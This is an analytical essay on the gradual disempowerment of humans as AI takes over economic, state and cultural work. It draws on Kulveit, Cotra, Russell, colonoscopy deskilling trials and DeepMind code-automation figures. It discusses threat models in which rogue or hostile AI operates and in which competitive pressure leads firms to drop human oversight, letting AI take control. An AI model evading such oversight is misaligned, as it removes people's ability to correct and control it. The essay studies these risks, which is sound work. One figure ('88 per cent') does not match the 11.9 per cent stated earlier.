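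AI could also speed up cultural change. People took decades to become wary of spam, propaganda bots and addictive feeds, and they may have much less time to learn to resist chatbots that are better company than their friends. Human culture might still flourish. Kulveit and colleagues compare this possibility to the cultures of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but little power over the countries they live in.

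### The state

Rulers have needed people to pay taxes, fight in armies and work in government offices. The historian Charles Tilly argued that this need helped make governments more responsive. Even an autocrat who wants a productive economy has to educate the workforce. In South Korea and Taiwan, educated citizens later helped bring about democracy.

Suppose a government taxes output at 30 per cent, and each pound it spends on schools raises what pupils later produce by £5. It gets back £1.50 in tax for each pound, so the spending pays for itself even if the government doesn't care about children. If AI does most of the work and the same pound adds only £2 of output, the government gets back 60 pence. It may still pay for schools because voters insist or because ministers believe in education, but it no longer has a financial reason to.

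Soldiers and police come from the population they control, and they can refuse orders from a government as well as from a coup plotter. A ruler who needs 100,000 of them to suppress a protest can't choose only people who would fire on a crowd, but a ruler who needs 200 drone operators might be able to. Officials and judges also use discretion when they apply the law. If AI drafts and interprets laws that have become too complicated for people to follow, citizens may need another AI to find out what their rights are.

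### Why one institution may not rescue another

People might hope to use one institution to correct another, since states regulate markets and public opinion restrains states, but companies can also influence both states and public opinion. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence legislation and public attitudes to smoking. A company that gains by replacing its staff with AI likewise has a reason to lobby for permission and advertise the benefits, and it has more money to do so once it has replaced them.

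Solving a problem in one part of society can also create one in another. If AI eliminates most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. That would solve the immediate problem of poverty, but the government would no longer depend on its citizens' taxes and they would depend on its payments, so economic leverage would shift from citizens to the state. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI by deciding what they may read gains power over what they believe.

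### What a successful defence adds

Defence against hostile AI gives governments good reasons to automate the work that has made them depend on people. They need wide surveillance to find rogue AI, and automatic responses because human teams are too slow. Taxes on AI companies can pay for all of it. Each step may be justified on its own, and none requires anyone to plan the kind of coup that Davidson and his co-authors describe. Once these steps are taken, a government can protect its territory without asking many citizens to fight or pay taxes.

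The same system could make protest less effective. Software that detects rogue agents coordinating online might also detect people organising a strike. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it puts any pressure on the government. Unlike a wartime measure, this surveillance would have no obvious end date, since someone could always build another hostile AI.

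Rights may not depend so closely on military need. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and its citizens kept the vote. But the country still needed volunteer soldiers, taxpayers and workers, so this is only a partial test. A defence that gives more people a necessary job, such as the locally run security Buterin wants, would weaken citizens' position less than a national system run by a few specialists.

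### Three related arguments

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, uses the phrase "obsolescence regime" for what the opening section called human obsolescence. *What we're doing here* introduces her blog as an attempt to think ahead to a future in which AI makes all the most important decisions. Her concept describes the pressure to hand decisions over to AI. Gradual disempowerment also covers what may happen to institutions afterwards, when they no longer need the people who used to make those decisions.

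In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell worries about enfeeblement, in which people let machines run their civilisation and lose the incentive to learn how it works or to teach their children. He cites E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, whose characters depend on a machine that nobody can repair when it fails. This could happen without competition, because people might choose to rely on machines for comfort. Russell thinks the remedy is cultural more than technical. People can also lose influence while keeping their abilities, as a skilled negotiator does when the other side doesn't need a deal.

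Drago and Laine (2025), in the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, focus on the motives of whoever controls the AI. They compare AI to oil. Governments that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and often do less for them, which economists call the resource curse. Drago's earlier post of the same name, which introduced the idea, argues that governments and companies living on AI revenue will get no return on investments such as educating people for work. Drago and Laine expect the change to begin inside companies, with a freeze on junior hiring followed by layoffs at higher and higher levels, which they call "pyramid replacement". In this scenario, a few people remain firmly in charge. Kulveit and colleagues also consider the possibility that nobody is in charge, because the systems have become too fast and complicated for their owners to direct.

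Norway is a well-known exception in the comparison with oil, having shared its oil wealth widely and remained a democracy. The usual explanation is that it had strong institutions before it found oil, which is encouraging for countries that already have working courts and elections. However, one reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo, the series' contrasting examples, differ in too many ways to show what institutions achieved by themselves. The reader also found it implausible that AI would become able to do every job and then stop improving, leaving a few owners permanently in control of systems that were still not dangerous. If the reader is right, the curse may describe a short period before a more dramatic one. Norway has also always needed its citizens, who still run its schools, police and oil platforms.

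### Would loyal AI warn people?

If everyone has an aligned AI, it could tell them that they are losing influence and help them keep it. This is a serious objection, because gradual disempowerment seems to require people to go on making choices they would regret.

Ten rival airlines might each ask a loyal AI whether to replace their human planners. Each AI might truthfully answer that the airline will lose customers if it waits, and that people will have less influence if all ten go ahead. An airline that believes both statements still has a reason to go ahead. The planners may have loyal AIs too, but those AIs can't make an airline keep its planners. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people can gradually lose influence even while every AI correctly follows its instructions.

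Besides giving warnings, loyal AI could draft an agreement among the airlines, check that each one keeps it, and find terms that all ten prefer to a race. Kulveit and colleagues recommend AI delegates that represent people's interests, and better tools for forecasting and bargaining. Aligned AI would make the problem easier to solve, as long as the people who stand to lose influence can still take part in the negotiations. Christiano's hope that AI might compete while people deliberate also depends on this, because deliberation is useless if nobody has to act on its result.

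### Ownership, votes and resistance

Perhaps everyone could live like pensioners, who have a good deal of influence without working. They vote, own houses and shares, and have pensions that governments rarely dare to cut.

The judges, police officers and tax officials who protect pensioners' rights expect to retire one day, so they have a personal stake in those rights that automated officials would lack. Ownership can also stop giving people power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and lost power to entrepreneurs. A family with a house and some savings might lose influence in a similar way if the new wealth comes from chips and robots it doesn't own. Giving everyone shares in AI companies would deal with this better than relying on existing savings. But it would protect people's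 incomes more reliably than their control, because shareholders can't direct managers whose decisions they don't understand.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects instead that these scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and that societies in them slide towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. He thinks people would organise, governments would take different paths, and conflict might break out before the technology arrived. He compares this to a bank run, in which depositors who believe a bank will fail can cause it to fail. Similarly, workers who expect AI to replace them may strike while they still have jobs.

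Jedlička's argument is a good reason to think a smooth, unnoticed decline less likely and to distrust precise forecasts. Kulveit and colleagues quote one such forecast from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who put the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result at 50 per cent. That is a personal judgement, and no data could yet support such an exact figure. But opposition works best while institutions still need the people who oppose them. For example, dockers can close a port by striking only if the cranes need drivers. The success of resistance may therefore depend mainly on whether it comes early enough.

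### Do people lose skills when they use AI?

The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the procedure. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system, and published their results in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors performed these 1,443 procedures. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent before the introduction to 22.4 per cent after it.

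A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

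| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither Norwegian group had become better or worse at working alone. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but the experienced ones did not measurably improve.

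Neither study settles the matter. The Polish one compared two periods without assigning doctors at random, so a change in the kind of patients or the season could explain part of the drop. The Norwegian one planned its three phases in advance, but it was too small to rule out a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent among experienced doctors, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some less experienced doctors also performed very few procedures in the last phase, one of them only 14. The circumstances differed too, because the Polish doctors kept using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian clinics removed it. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, another 2026 review, suggests that doctors may come to depend on the system, but leaves open whether it changes where they look or how well they concentrate.

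This evidence concerns enfeeblement much more than gradual disempowerment. Doctors who have grown careless keep their bargaining power as long as the hospital needs doctors, but once it doesn't, it can ignore even excellent ones. Lost skills matter to the wider argument if people later want to take work back from AI, or have to, for example because a defensive agent stops during an attack.

### Does human work shift to overseeing AI?

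The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people will remain necessary. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when inventions come fast. During the industrial revolution, machines took over much physical labour and many people moved to operating the machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar shift, in which a growing share of human work is specifying what AI should do and controlling how it does it. If they are right, institutions will keep needing people, which would remove the main cause of gradual disempowerment.

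At Google DeepMind, too, programmers had stopped typing most of the code but were still needed. According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, figures published by Google DeepMind in October 2026 show that AI made 91.3 per cent of the laboratory's code changes as of September. But only 11.9 per cent of the finished changes that AI submitted for inclusion had needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. For the rest, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote important parts themselves.

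Science seems to be moving the same way. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) discusses how scientists could check the coming wave of AI-generated ideas, and describes this checking as the new bottleneck. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports a study in which researchers used AI a great deal but got less help from it in the laboratory, where somebody still has to run the experiments.

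The 88 per cent figure describes one company at one moment, and we can't tell how fast it is falling without earlier figures measured the same way. A related measure, the share of Google's new code written by AI, rose from 25 per cent in October 2024 to 50 per cent a year later and then to 75 per cent, with human developers reviewing all of it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. On 29 November 2026, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He also said that people would keep overseeing the process, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026).

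Engineers who steer AI at DeepMind are also a tiny part of the population. Their work could remain essential while most other people lost their economic leverage, so the figure is weak evidence of whether the public will keep its influence.

Another difficulty with oversight is that it takes time. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of human work. AI can take over 90 of them, but people need the other 10 to give instructions and check the results. The last column of the table compares how long the project takes with and without those 10 hours.

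| AI's speed compared with a person | Hours of AI work | Hours of human work | Total | How much faster without the human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed | 90 | 10 | 100 | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 9 | 10 | 19 | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 0.9 | 10 | 10.9 | 12 times |

As AI speeds up, people's share of the time the work takes rises from 10 to 92 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that oversight would then be most of what is left for people to do. But skipping oversight, which at first saves only a little time, would by then make a company twelve times as fast as a competitor who keeps it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that AI companies using AI in their safety work face the same choice between checking everything, which slows them down, and no longer checking, which gives the AI the power to take over.

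Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep control of AI systems they can't yet rely on, because mistakes made without oversight would hurt their business. That incentive weakens as AI becomes more reliable. Companies therefore have the least commercial reason to keep people involved in the best case for defence, where alignment succeeds and AI rarely makes mistakes.

### Remedies and what they cost

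Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring people's influence, strengthening it, and limiting AI's. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. The disadvantages below are rough judgements of what a company or country would lose by adopting a remedy while its rivals don't.

| Remedy | Example | Cost of adopting it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring human influence | Publishing the share of large corporate decisions that AI makes | Low, apart from paperwork and some disclosure to rivals |
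| Keeping manual skills | Doctors carrying out some procedures without AI | Moderate, and highest where AI helps most |
| Reserving decisions for people | Requiring a judge or minister to decide | High where speed matters, low elsewhere |
| Taxing AI revenue to support human work | Subsidising jobs in care and teaching | Potentially high, if companies move abroad |
| Providing AI delegates | Giving each citizen an AI that bargains on their behalf | Mainly computing power, but people depend on AI more |

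Measuring human influence is cheap enough that any country can start without waiting for the others. Governments already track labour's share of national income, and Kulveit and colleagues would add AI's share, the amount AI spends without supervision, the proportion of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of new laws. These numbers can mislead, because a manager who signs whatever an AI recommends would count as a human decision-maker, just as an official who approves every request from a defensive agent seems to be in control. It might be more useful to measure how often people overrule the AI and whether anything changes when they do.

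The Norwegian results suggest how practising without AI might affect patients. If the AI caused the whole 7.6-percentage-point increase in polyp detection among less experienced doctors, having them work without it one time in five would mean finding polyps in about 15 fewer patients per 1,000. For experienced doctors, whose detection rate did not measurably improve with the AI, the same rule might make almost no difference. A hospital could therefore keep a reserve of skill with little loss in detection by having its experienced staff practise without AI. That becomes harder if it stops training new doctors because it expects AI to replace them.

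Reserving decisions for people does little harm when the decisions are rare and can wait. A country loses no trade by taking six months to amend its constitution. In business and war, the harm can compound. If rules that keep people in charge reduce a country's annual growth by one percentage point, its economy will be nearly 40 per cent smaller after 50 years than it would have been. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the countries whose people had the least influence would then have the most powerful economies, and they regard such rules mainly as stopgaps.

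AI delegates avoid much of this drawback because they can negotiate at the speed of other AI systems. They suit a world in which alignment has succeeded, and they could help people who can't afford lawyers or lobbyists. But a delegate needs something to bargain with, and its client needs a way to tell a good settlement from a bad one. Property, votes and a few skills that institutions still need would make a delegate's job easier, so delegates work better alongside the other remedies than in place of them.

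An international agreement could spread the burden of the more demanding remedies, since no country would lose ground by keeping people in charge if its rivals did the same. Enforcing one would be harder than enforcing a limit on computing power, because inspectors can count the chips in a data centre but would struggle to tell whether a minister had made a decision or only signed it.
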